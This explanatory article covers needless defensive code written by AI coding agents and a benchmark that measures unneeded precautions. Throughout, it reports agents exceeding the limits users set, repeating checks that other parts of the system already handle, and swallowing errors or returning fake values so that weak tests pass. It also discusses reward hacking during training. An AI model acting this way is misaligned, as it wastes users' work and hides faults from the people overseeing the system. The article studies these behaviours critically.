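# Performative caution in AI-written code and its security costs

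## Defensive code, and when a check only looks careful

Defensive code checks for, catches or works around conditions that could make a program fail. Nearly all serious software contains some. AI models add a lot of it to the software they write, and since 2025 programmers have complained publicly that much of it guards against things that are unlikely to happen. Performative caution is a name for this excess code, which looks careful to a reader but reduces no real risk. The name describes the code's effect and doesn't imply that the model intends it.

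It is unsettled why models write this way. One suspicion is that the people and programs that grade a model's work during training give higher scores to code that looks careful. A separate worry is security, because every extra path through a program can go wrong or give an attacker something else to try. Both issues involve a few ordinary programming techniques that a good engineer would use in the right place.

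### Exceptions, checks, fallbacks and wrappers

An exception is a structured report of an error in a running program. OpenMV's *Handling errors* explains that raising an exception in Python stops the current function call, and Python then looks for a handler in the surrounding code. A programmer supplies a handler by putting the risky lines in a block marked `try` and the response in a block marked `except` (Java and several other languages use `catch`). If no handler exists, the program usually stops and prints a description of the error. Users dislike this, but the programmer learns what broke and where. A swallowed exception is one that the program catches without reporting the error to the function's callers (the other parts of the program that use it) or to the people who operate the system.

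An input check, or input validation, tests whether data has an acceptable form before the program uses it, such as whether an age is a number or a date exists. A fallback is a value or route that a program uses when the intended one fails, as when a weather app cannot reach its server and shows this morning's forecast instead. A compatibility wrapper is code that keeps an old interface or behaviour working after the code behind it has changed. If a library renames a function, a wrapper under the old name can pass each call to the new one so that older programs keep running.

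All of these belong at system boundaries, the points where data enters a program from outside its control. Users mistype, networks drop, another company may change its data format without notice, and some senders are hostile. MDN's *Input validation* describes attacks in which a website accepts malicious input and inadvertently executes it as code or as a command. *The Myth of Trust*, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, tells Java programmers to validate data that crosses a trust boundary unless the code producing it guarantees that it is valid. When one function has already checked a value it passes to another, repeating the same check catches nothing new.

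The boundary is often also the best place to respond to an error, because the user is there to correct it. An example in the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* asks the user for a whole number, catches the exception if the user types something else, and asks again. Code deeper in a program has no user to ask and less information about what the user wanted. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* gives the example of a function that copies a file from one machine to another. If the function retries for an hour before giving up, it holds up the application that called it, which may have several other servers available and could switch to one of them at once. The lab advises that each layer define its failures clearly, report them, and let the caller decide how to respond.

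### Redundant checks with a purpose

Redundant checks can still be useful. Security engineers have long followed the principle of defence in depth, which NIST's *defense-in-depth* glossary entry defines as a strategy of setting up barriers across multiple layers of an organisation. The Center for Internet Security's *Defense-in-Depth* explains that these layers are needed because any one mechanism may fail. A company might filter traffic at the edge of its network, check each request again inside the application, and restrict what the application's database account can do, even though each measure would be unnecessary if the others always worked.

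The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, is the standard warning against removing such layers. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) counted six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine delivered massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, while the Therac-25 relied more on software for the same functions (Leveson, *Safeware*). The manufacturer's later fixes included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner valued this circuit as an independent protection against both hardware failures and software errors.

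The interlock adds protection because it is independent of the software and does not share its bugs. Five copies of one check in five functions add much less, because a single misunderstanding can make all five wrong, and the copies can become inconsistent as programmers edit them. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, suggests parsing raw input in a distinct layer of the program, since scattered parsing code is prone to errors and inconsistencies that create weaknesses.

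### A price that turns into zero

The function below adapts an example that a programmer posted online to show what AI models tend to write. It looks up the price of an item in a shop's database.

```python
def get_price(connection, item_id):
    try:
        rows = connection.query(
            "SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
        return rows[0]["price"]
    except Exception:
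        log.warning("Could not read price; returning 0 to avoid a crash")
        return 0
```

If the lookup succeeds, the function returns the price. If anything goes wrong, it logs a warning and returns 0. The checkout code can't tell whether the 0 means a free item or a broken database, so it charges the customer nothing. An operator who watches for crashes sees none, and the warning helps only someone who reads the log. A colleague who skims the change before approving it sees error handling and a helpful message, which are usually signs of careful work.

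Testers can miss the problem too. Suppose the table is called `products`, but the model wrote `items`. Every lookup fails, and every price is 0. A test that checks that the shop's page loads will pass, and so will a test that checks that the function returns a number. Without the `try` block, both tests would fail, and a developer would probably find the wrong name within minutes. A stricter test that stores an item costing 12 and expects 12 back fails with or without the block, so the block improves the score only when the tests are weak.

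The honest version is shorter:

```python
def get_price(connection, item_id):
    rows = connection.query(
        "SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
    return rows[0]["price"]
```

When the database is down, this function raises an exception, which travels up to code that can respond sensibly. The page might show "price unavailable" and refuse the sale. A missing item needs separate thought. If customers can type an item number into the address bar, an unknown number is an ordinary event at a system boundary, and the program should answer it with "no such item", never with a price. (In a login check the same habit can end in the program granting access because the check itself broke down, which engineers call failing open.)

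The Daily WTF, a website that collects bad code, published a clearer example. A developer who relied on an AI model had submitted Python code that checks a record for missing fields. When a field is missing, the code logs an error, which is reasonable, but then raises an exception, catches it on the next line and discards it. Deleting the steps that raise and catch the exception wouldn't change what the program does.

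### A test for performative caution

Defensive code is probably performative if nobody can name the failure it guards against, if that failure cannot happen at that point in the program, or if another part of the system already handles it.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unneeded precautions, defines a risk as a nameable failure that could affect the outcome of a task. The evidence in the code and the user's instructions determines how an agent should treat that risk. If the evidence shows that the failure cannot arise, the agent doesn't need to do anything more about it. If the evidence shows that something else is responsible for handling the failure, such as a service that runs the tests automatically, the agent should rely on that. Instructions can also limit the amount of checking or state that the user accepts the risk. A precaution counts as unnecessary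 when it goes beyond the treatment that the evidence establishes and is also outside the smallest set of actions sufficient for the task.

Defence in depth passes the three questions. A control fault in the Therac-20 could have produced a dangerous beam, and the interlocks were there in case the other protections missed it. The price function also guards against a real failure, a lost database connection, but it responds by returning 0, which turns a visible fault into a wrong price. So a check that guards against something real can still be performative if its response leaves the risk unchanged or makes it worse.

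Asking whether code can fail also helps only if the answer is correct. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to an unprotected conversion of one number, called horizontal bias, from one format to another. Engineers had asked whether such conversions could fail, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80%, because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about horizontal bias, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

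The details of the Ariane 5 failure complicate the case for checking everything. The conversion that caused the failure was in alignment software that kept running after lift-off because of a requirement from earlier Ariane models. That requirement did not apply to Ariane 5, and the Board presumed that the team had kept the software because it worked well on Ariane 4 and changing it seemed unwise. The specification also required the processor to shut down on any exception, and the backup unit ran the same software and failed as well. The Board thought the computers could instead have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. That would have been a good fallback, because a rocket in flight cannot stop for repairs the way a shop can refuse a sale while someone repairs the database.

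### How the complaint became public

The complaint reached a wide audience on 9 October 2025, when Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, posted that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", even in extremely unlikely cases. He said he did not know what the labs were doing to the models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores, and jokingly asked for better rewards in cases of exceptions. A second post showed a function for dividing one number by another, with excessive precautions. Several people quoted its message that division had succeeded "without known trauma". The first post drew almost 6,900 likes within about a day. One reply described recent models inserting fake values so that a function could never fail. Another welcomed a newer model's defensive style as an improvement on earlier models, which swallowed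 exceptions.

Jokes and likes show that many programmers recognised the pattern, but not how often it occurs. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, the engineer Sean Goedecke describes a specific problem it causes. He had asked a coding agent, an AI model that reads, edits and runs code in a repository over many steps, to group the pages of a wiki by topic. A natural choice was the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. He writes that agents given such a job usually add a cruder fallback, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, in case the method fails. A developer who tries out the result may then be evaluating the alphabetical grouping without knowing it. He finds fallbacks merely annoying in production code, since a reviewer can remove them, but they can spoil the experiment in a prototype, because people rarely read its code line by line.

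The fullest statement of the complaint is *The Coming Loop*, published on 23 June 2026 by Armin Ronacher, who created Flask, a popular tool for building websites in Python. Ronacher calls the code that models write without close supervision "too defensive, too complex, too local in its reasoning". When a model finds a failure in one place, it adds a defence there. Ronacher thinks it is often better to make the bad state impossible. For example, if the code that saves a record rejects any record without a date, the code that reads records never has to handle a missing date. He reports that models seldom arrive at that design unprompted, and that when they do, they still write handlers for the errors it has ruled out.

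His title refers to a newer way of working, in which an outer program keeps sending an agent back to a task until some signal marks it as finished. If each pass adds one more small defence, Ronacher argues, the system grows harder to understand while appearing more robust. He also thinks hands-off tools were producing worse code in mid-2026 than developers had been getting the previous autumn. This is one expert's experience, and he says that taste plays a part in it. He does praise such loops for translating code between languages, for performance experiments and for security scanning.

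### How coding models learn

A coding model first learns by imitation. It trains on enormous amounts of text and code to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In doing so it picks up the habits that are common in the training data, good or bad.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Willison (2025) quotes a year-end review in which Karpathy called training against automatically checkable rewards the new major stage of 2025. In a common version the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each score with the average of the group. In simplified form, attempt *i* out of *n* receives the advantage

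$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

where *r* is the score. Suppose that two attempts out of eight pass the tests and score 1, while six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so the passing attempts receive +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. If the two passed because they swallowed an error, swallowing errors becomes more likely. The credit is also coarse. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the maker of the Cursor editor, describes applying the final score to everything the model produced in an attempt. A useless check in a successful program shares in the reward, although across many attempts that luck should even out unless the check itself affects the score.

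Much therefore depends on the grader. The simplest kind runs the program against tests and returns pass or fail. A reward model is trained to predict which outputs people prefer, and its scores are then used to train another model. *CodeScaler* (2026), which proposes a reward model for code, reports that earlier attempts struggled to match test-based training and often suffered from reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the job. An AI judge is a language model that assesses an output directly. Developers also combine signals. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) builds a reward from five parts: whether the code can be extracted from the model's answer, whether it parses, how closely it resembles a reference solution, its score from 0 to 10 on the automatic style and error checker Pylint, and the share of tests it passes. The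 Composer 2 team rewarded correctness, succinctness and conformance to engineering principles, and added rewards for coding style. It also watched for odd habits as they emerged, such as when the model began leaving long trains of reasoning in code comments.

*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every such grader is only a proxy for what the user wants, and that training widens the gap between the two. For example, judges that read a web page's source code could be exploited through length, so the team built a judge that operates the page in a live browser.

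### Four candidate explanations

Karpathy and Goedecke both guessed that reinforcement learning is to blame. At least four explanations are plausible, and they make different predictions.

Graders may reward code for looking careful. Human raters, reward models and many AI judges all assess code by reading it. They can easily see a `try` block or a comment about rare cases, but the guarantee that makes it unnecessary may be in another file. If this is why models write unnecessary checks, then adding a check that doesn't change what a program does should raise the program's score. Models should also add more precautions when the context suggests that the grader values caution. Some of the unnecessary checks should be ones that never fire, since a check can impress a reader without doing anything. The Qwen result about length is suggestive, though longer code is not the same as more cautious-looking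 code.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on a reader, is that crashes fail tests, so a model trained on tests learns to suppress errors. Goedecke similarly argues that code with fallbacks is more likely to succeed during training. If so, models should add broad handlers and invent default values mainly where an error would otherwise reach a test. The habit should also weaken when tests require an error, such as a test that gives the function a dead connection and expects an exception. This explanation doesn't account for duplicate checks on conditions that never arise, because those checks don't change the test result.

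Tests can also let surplus code through without favouring it. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines AI-written repairs to real software on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks. In 494 of 1,703 repairs that passed the tests (29.0%), the model kept logic that the human developer had removed and added a condition or bypass around it. For 34 tasks in which deletion was a large part of the human repair, the researchers added a check that the old code was gone, though they note that keeping it is sometimes valid. Of 136 fresh attempts by four newer models, 86 passed the original tests, and a grader using only those tests would have scored them all alike. Only 57 of the 86 also passed the extra check.

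Imitation alone might explain the habit. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents* (2026) notes that the training data includes large numbers of open-source and insecure repositories. Tutorials are another likely source because they favour short examples that do not crash. The OpenMV tutorial's first illustration of `try` and `except` sets a number to 0 when the conversion fails, which is harmless in a lesson but follows the same pattern as the price function. If imitation is the cause, the habit should be present before reinforcement learning begins, and its strength should vary between programming languages with the habits of the people who wrote the training code. Changing the data should also change the behaviour. Ebrahimi and colleagues report a similar effect in a pilot study, where adding examples of deletion to a small model's training made it less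 likely to leave old code in place.

The last explanation, and the most charitable to the models, is that a model may not know what the surrounding code guarantees. As Stack Overflow notes, the training data does not include the user's own code base, and an agent working on one function may never open the file that already checks the input. Adding a check is then a reasonable response to uncertainty. If this were the whole explanation, surplus checks would disappear once the agent had the relevant evidence. However, the agents that Luo and colleagues tested still took unneeded precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs with the evidence available. Missing context could still account for many cases in everyday use, where the evidence is harder to find.

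These causes can also reinforce one another, which makes them hard to separate from outside a lab. A model might learn the return-zero pattern from tutorials and keep it because weak tests let it pass, and a style reward might strengthen the habit slightly. When one training run rewards both passing tests and style, as Composer 2's did, a change in the finished model's habits does not show which reward caused it.

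## ParanoiaEval: a test of unneeded precautions by coding agents

The same exception handler can be essential in one repository and pointless in another, so counting handlers can't show how often AI models take needless precautions. The ParanoiaEval benchmark, which Luo and colleagues released in October 2026, instead gives an agent two versions of the same task, only one of which contains a fact that makes a particular precaution unnecessary. An agent that pays attention to evidence should take the precaution less often when that fact is present.

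### From work sessions to paired tasks

The researchers started from 18,922 anonymised sessions in which developers used coding agents for everyday work. They split the sessions into single tasks and had several AI models search each task for precautions that seemed excessive. They kept every task that at least one model flagged, which left 6,078 candidates. Two experts then read each candidate independently and kept it only if both agreed that the record showed a precaution, the failure it was meant to prevent, and evidence that the agent had done more than it needed to. They excluded wrong conclusions, ineffective checks, refusals on safety grounds and checks the user had asked for. That left 5,574 examples.

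Dividing 5,574 by 18,922 doesn't give a valid rate, because a session can contain several tasks and the experts didn't read the pieces that no AI screener had flagged.

The experts then grouped the examples by why the precaution was unnecessary, regardless of its type, and arrived at 44 recurring situations. A backup copy, for instance, can be pointless because a script can regenerate the file, because version control already stores the old version, or because the user has decided to throw the file away. Two other experts sorted a separate sample of 100 examples, and all of them fit into the 44 situations.

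The team turned the situations into tests by writing four tasks for each of 50 open-source projects, 34 in Python and 16 in Go. Each task has two versions, which makes 200 pairs. The team used snapshots of the projects from after 1 July 2026, later than the models' training data. It also deleted any instruction files for coding assistants, since those might specify how careful an agent should be. Both versions of a task use the same automatic test to check whether the agent completed it.

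The deciding fact is always a statement about the world, such as "this is the final version", and never an order, such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to work out what follows from it. In 89 of the pairs, the two instructions are identical and the fact is in the repository. In the other 111, the instructions differ. Two experts checked each pair to make sure that nothing else had changed and that the agent would run into the risk while doing the task.

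### Four ways to treat a risk

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists four ways an organisation can respond to a negative risk: accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid it. Luo and colleagues took this scheme from NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (2025) and applied it to agents. They argue that three questions cover every case. Can the failure happen? If it can, is somebody else responsible for dealing with it? If nobody else is, does the user want the risk reduced, or has the user decided to accept it?

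Avoidance means that the source of the risk is gone. In business this is something a manager does, for example by dropping a dangerous product. In the benchmark the repository has usually done it before the agent arrives. One task asks the agent to replace an old way of counting the 1s in a binary number with `int.bit_count()`, a method that Python has had since version 3.10. The project requires Python 3.10 or later, so a fallback like this one could never run:

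```python
try:
    n = bitmap.bit_count()
except AttributeError:      # Python older than 3.10
    n = bin(bitmap).count("1")
```

In the paired version, a note in the file explains that a separate tool, still built for Python 3.8, uses a copy of this code, so the same four lines have a purpose.

Transfer means that another person or mechanism is responsible for the risk. In the example, the agent must fix a bug in Dynaconf, a Python library that loads a program's settings. Dynaconf caught every import error and treated it as a missing file, which hid real faults inside settings files. The project's continuous integration service automatically tests each proposed change on three operating systems and six versions of Python, so an agent that runs the full set of tests itself duplicates that work. In the paired version, the researchers deleted the service's configuration, so nothing else would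 run the tests.

Mitigation means reducing a risk, but only as far as the user has asked. In one task, the user wants to know whether some tests pass, and the instruction states that running one named test file "is all that is needed". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ran that file and reported 69 passes after 10.3 seconds. When the researchers left that sentence out, the model ran the project's broadest test command, which included optional components that needed software missing from the machine. That run took 44.6 seconds and reported 86 errors irrelevant to the user's question.

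Acceptance means the user has made a decision and will bear the risk. In one task, a user asks the agent to correct a function that builds the wrong web address for message queues in China, and adds, "I will add the tests myself." GPT-5.6 Luna corrected the function, ran the existing tests once and stopped. When the request didn't include the sentence about tests, it also wrote a new test, which was reasonable because nobody else had offered to. In other acceptance tasks, the typical unneeded precaution is asking the user to reconfirm a decision or keeping an old code path that the user wanted to replace.

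Avoidance and transfer correspond closely to performative caution because they concern failures that cannot happen or that something else already handles. Mitigation and acceptance have more to do with whether an agent respects the user's limits. For example, an agent that runs a test twice when the user asked for one run wastes some time but doesn't write any careful-looking code.

### How the scoring works

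An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the full record of each run and an answer card listing the smallest set of actions sufficient for the task. The judge ignored ordinary good practice, such as one targeted test, a rerun after a fix, or a final look at the changes. For any action beyond these, it decided whether the action would be reasonable without the deciding fact. If so, the judge treated the action as a response to the risk in question and counted the run as a violation.

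Each task tracks only one risk, so an agent that adds many needless checks against other risks can still have no violations. But one quick extra test run is enough for a violation.

The judge agreed with human experts on 96.5% of 200 runs it had not seen before. Because the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models tested, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rejudge 3,200 of the runs. Sonnet 5 was slightly stricter overall. It found violations in 60.5% of the Claude Opus 5 runs in this subset, compared with 58.0% for the first judge, and in 24.3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs, compared with 23.0%. The gap between the judges did not vary significantly from model to model, so there is little sign that either favoured its own maker's models.

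The violation rate is the share of runs with the fact present in which the agent took the unnecessary precaution anyway. Evidence responsiveness compares that rate with the rate for the versions that lack the fact:

$$\text{responsiveness} = 1 - \frac{\text{rate with the fact}}{\text{rate without the fact}}$$

Claude Opus 5 took the precaution in 58.7% of runs with the fact and 78.7% without it, so its responsiveness is 1 − 58.7/78.7, or 25.4%. The fact makes the precaution unnecessary, so an ideal agent would never take it when given the fact and would score 100%. An agent that ignored the fact would score 0%, and a negative score means the agent took the precaution more often with the fact than without it.

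The 78.7% figure is included for comparison and isn't an error rate. Without the fact, nothing rules out the precaution, so taking it may be sensible.

### Results for eight models

Each model attempted all 400 task versions three times, for 9,600 runs in total. The Claude models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the GPT models in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, all at a high reasoning effort setting.

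| Model | Tasks completed | Violation rate (fact present) | Same precaution, fact absent | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 58.7% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.4% | 22.2% | 45.5% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 11.2% | 30.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.3% | 17.7% | 51.3% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.6% | 21.0% | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5% | 18.2% | 42.7% | 57.4% |
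| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8% | 19.2% | 41.0% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 25.5% | 45.2% | 43.4% |

(Luo and colleagues averaged responsiveness over the three rounds, so it can differ by a tenth of a point or so from what the other columns give.)

Every model took fewer precautions when the fact was present, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. Across all eight models, the fact halved the rate of precautions, from 48.4% to 24.2%. So these agents use evidence about whether a precaution is needed, but inconsistently.

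Opus 5 accounts for the top of the 11.2% to 58.7% range; the next highest rate is 25.5%. In a separate analysis, *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Opus 5 averaged 69.8 actions and 9.2 test runs on one astronomy software task, compared with 20.2 actions and 3.6 test runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 also took twice as many actions after it had finished changing the code. This single task was chosen as an illustration, but the results are consistent with Opus 5 checking far more than its competitors do.

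Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest violation rate, but this may be because it took fewer precautions to begin with, rather than because it has the best judgement. It took the precaution in only 30.0% of runs without the fact, the lowest figure of the eight models. A model that never took any precautions would have a violation rate of 0%, but it would also leave out the checks that matter. Haiku 4.5 took the precaution in 51.3% of runs without the fact and 17.7% of runs with it, which is better evidence that it was telling the two versions apart.

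A high responsiveness score doesn't show that a model is careful when it should be. In the bit-counting task, both versions have the same automatic test and the same reference solution, a two-line change with no fallback, so an agent that ignored the note about Python 3.8 would pass. ParanoiaEval therefore measures excess caution but largely doesn't measure missing caution.

Models that completed more tasks tended, if anything, to have higher violation rates (rank correlation 0.55), but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), and eight models are too few to establish a trend. The two models with the highest completion rates, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, had violation rates of 21.0% and 58.7%, respectively.

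### Avoidance, and evidence that agents may not read

The averages across models look very different once they are split by treatment.

| Treatment | Precaution taken, fact absent | Violation rate (fact present) | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 39.2% | 30.2% | 21.3% |
| Transfer | 21.8% | 20.9% | 7.9% |
| Mitigation | 78.5% | 26.4% | 67.4% |
| Acceptance | 54.0% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

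Avoidance, the treatment closest to what Karpathy and Ronacher complained about, has the highest violation rate. Its 50 tasks cover eight situations. The largest group, with 11 tasks, concerns values that come only from inside the program and whose validity another part of the code already guarantees. Agents typically add an unneeded check for a missing value, a wrong type or a number out of range. Seven tasks involve files or messages in a format the project itself controls, where agents typically add rigid format checks, broad exception handling or a silent default, as in the price function that returns 0. In six more tasks, the agent rechecks something that a type or data schema has already settled.

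Four of the other avoidance tasks test whether agents add fallbacks for unsupported versions, five test for locks and retries where only one process writes, and seven test for retries or configuration options in a script that will run only once. The remaining ten test for backups and integrity checks on files that a script can regenerate or that the agent is only moving within the same workspace. The 30.2% figure combines all of these, so it isn't the rate at which agents write needless exception handlers.

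The individual models ranged from 12.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 48.7% for Opus 5, with GPT-5.5 second at 42.7%. On average, the GPT models did worse on avoidance than on any other treatment. Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall responsiveness, at 65.5%, mostly because of mitigation and acceptance. But its responsiveness on avoidance was 0.0%, meaning it guarded against a failure just as often when the repository indicated that the failure was impossible.

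The difference may arise because agents are bad at drawing conclusions from code, or because they never saw the deciding fact. For mitigation and acceptance, that fact is in the instruction, which every agent receives. For avoidance and transfer, it is mostly in the repository, perhaps in a configuration file that the agent has no other reason to open. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that not seeing the fact could account for part of the difference, and that separating the two explanations would require pairs with the same fact in both places.

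The avoidance results therefore leave open how much of the habit comes from missing information.

The transfer results are stranger, because the fact had almost no effect. Agents duplicated someone else's precaution in 21.8% of runs when nobody else was responsible and in 20.9% when somebody was, a difference well within chance. Three of the eight models had negative responsiveness. Agents may treat a file describing the project's automatic tests as a list of things to run, but the benchmark doesn't test this. The transfer results for individual models are also noisy. GPT-5.6 Luna's violation rate was 16% in the first round, 2% in the second and 22% in the third. Each round had only 50 tasks, so 2% is a single task.

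Mitigation shows the opposite pattern. Agents exceeded the limit in 78.5% of runs when it wasn't stated and in 26.4% when it was. Luo and colleagues connect this to an old observation in risk management, that mitigation has no natural stopping point, since a person can always run another test, so somebody has to set a limit.

### Why passing the tests changes nothing

Of the runs that contained a violation, 92.7% passed the task's automatic test. The average pass rate across models for all runs with the fact present was about 94%, so a violation made very little difference to whether a run passed.

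A reward based only on tests that pass with or without a pointless guard can't discourage a model from adding one. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, all eight pass, and four contain a pointless guard. Every attempt scores 1 and the average is 1, so by the arithmetic in the previous section, every attempt gets an advantage of 0. Training then leaves the guards as common as before. If two attempts fail for an unrelated reason, the six that pass all receive the same credit, with or without the guard.

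Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, made this argument more general. They call a step a silent fork if the agent could choose either a proportionate or an excessive action next, and every available action leads to the same chance of success. For example, the test that the user asked for has just passed, and the agent can either submit its work or run the test again. Write *c* for the shared chance of success, and π(*a*) for the probability that the model chooses action *a*. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters θ in the direction

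$$\sum_a c\,\nabla_\theta \pi(a) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so the adjustment from that step is zero. The same holds for more elaborate methods that credit each step by how much it raised the chance of success, because no step at a silent fork raises that chance.

The result explains why the habit persists but not where it came from, since a reward that neither favors nor penalizes extra checks wouldn't create them. ParanoiaEval suggests that models may learn to check their own work thoroughly and then keep checking after it stops being useful. That would make sense if thoroughness helps on hard training tasks, where an extra test sometimes catches a real mistake. It is also compatible with a grader that rewards the appearance of care. The benchmark never varied what the agents believed about who would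 assess their work, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

The silent-fork argument doesn't cover a handler that hides an error from a weak test, since that does change the score.

### What developers thought of the results

Luo and colleagues also asked 20 developers to rate 800 runs, half with a violation and half without. All the developers had at least five years of professional experience and used coding agents regularly. Two of them rated each run. Every run came from a version with the fact present and had completed its task. The raters didn't know which model had done the work or how the judge had labelled it.

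On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 2.58 for runs with a violation and 3.85 for runs without one. Developers would have accepted the output as it stood in 38% of runs with a violation and 78% of runs without. Among runs with a violation, satisfaction was 3.05 when the excess was only a line or two of code or one quick extra test, and developers would have accepted 52% of the outputs. When the agent had done something more substantial, such as adding a fallback, a new file or a backup procedure, satisfaction fell to 2.20 and acceptance to 27%.

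| Treatment | Satisfaction with a violation | Satisfaction without | Accepted with a violation | Accepted without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 2.72 | 3.82 | 45% | 78% |
| Transfer | 2.64 | 3.84 | 40% | 77% |
| Mitigation | 2.35 | 3.90 | 28% | 80% |
| Acceptance | 2.61 | 3.84 | 39% | 77% |

Avoidance bothered developers least, and they accepted 45% of the outputs that contained a precaution against an impossible failure, compared with 28% of those in which the agent had exceeded a stated limit. This might be because needless guards inconvenience developers less than long, unwanted test runs do, or because guards are harder to object to.

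These raters had advantages that an ordinary code reviewer lacks. The record they read included the fact that settled whether the precaution was needed, and the researchers had told them that the agent had completed the task correctly. The rating scale also directed their attention to maintainability, running time and the corrections they would need to make, all of which surplus work affects. A reviewer who doesn't know that the project requires Python 3.10 may well regard a fallback for older versions as thoughtful. The study is good evidence that experienced developers dislike precautions they can see are unneeded, but it doesn't show how they react to code that merely looks careful.

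### Limits, and results for newer models

ParanoiaEval does not measure security. Its automatic tests check only whether the task was completed, and nobody attacked the finished code or checked whether a needless fallback had introduced a vulnerability. The benchmark would count a violation the same whether it was harmless clutter or a serious security flaw.

The overall violation rate is a poor estimate of how much performative code a model writes, because many violations aren't code. They include repeated test runs, requests for confirmation and backup files, and 28 of the 50 mitigation tasks call for no changes to the repository. Even the avoidance rate is only an approximation, because some tasks outside avoidance also concern surplus code. In three acceptance tasks, the unneeded precaution is a compatibility wrapper added after the user has agreed to break compatibility, and in five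 transfer tasks it is a second layer of retries or validation around a library that already has one.

The researchers ran each company's models only in that company's tool, so a difference between Claude and GPT could come from the tool. The tasks cover Python and Go, the developers who rated the runs came from one region, and the facts that settle each case are clearer than in real projects, where evidence is often scattered or contradictory. The benchmark also gives no violation rate for human programmers doing the same tasks. People write unneeded code too. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than developers did on a standard set of bug repairs.

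*Silent Forks*, a paper by a group that overlaps with the ParanoiaEval team, tested four newer models on 48 other tasks, all in the same minimal tool. It used fixed rules instead of an AI judge to identify excessive actions. When the instruction stated how much checking the task required, GPT-6.1 Sol did more than that in 2.6% of runs, GLM-5.3 in 3.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 5.7% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 21.4%. When the instruction left the amount open, the rates of disproportionate checking were 64.0%, 82.6%, 78.5% and 97.9%, respectively.

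The low figures don't prove that newer models have improved, because the tasks, the tool and the scoring all differ from ParanoiaEval's. The high figures come mostly from runs scored as disproportionate because the agent ran the project's full test suite, which many engineers would consider normal and which ParanoiaEval usually permits. Without those runs, the rates fall to 14.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 31.6% for GLM-5.3, 25.7% for Opus 5.5 and 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

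Excessive runs again passed about as often as the others, between 98.8% and 100% of the time for each model, but took about 1.46 times as long as proportionate runs of the same task. In at least 89% of excessive runs, the first excessive command left the repository unchanged. For these models, then, the paper mostly measures surplus checking by the agent, which has little bearing on the guards and fallbacks that end up in the software.

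## Comparisons of AI and human code: missing checks as well as surplus ones

ParanoiaEval recorded excessive caution in agents. Other researchers comparing AI and human code have concluded nearly the opposite, that models leave out checks a programmer would have written. This complaint predates the one about excessive caution. Research from 2024 had already called AI code "bare-bones", meaning that it handled well-formed input and little else. If that is still true, the needless handlers that programmers mock could be memorable exceptions, and the main security risk would be missing checks.

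### Missing conditions in Java functions

The most direct comparison comes from *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 Java tasks taken from real open-source projects. For each task, a model received a description, some surrounding code and the function's name and parameters, and had to write the body. The researchers discarded answers that didn't compile and compared the rest with the function a human developer had written for the same task.

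The latest version of the paper finds that 35.2% of the models' functions were less robust than the human ones, compared with 43.1% in earlier versions. Over 90% of the shortfalls were missing conditional checks, such as a test for an empty list. Of these omissions, 70% were in the first line of the function, where programmers usually check the arguments. Some were plainly bugs. For example, one function that takes a text and a list of search terms fails its tests because the model didn't check either argument.

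The models often came close to writing the missing check. In the earlier version, `if` was among the model's three most likely next tokens in 69% of the places where a conditional was needed but missing.

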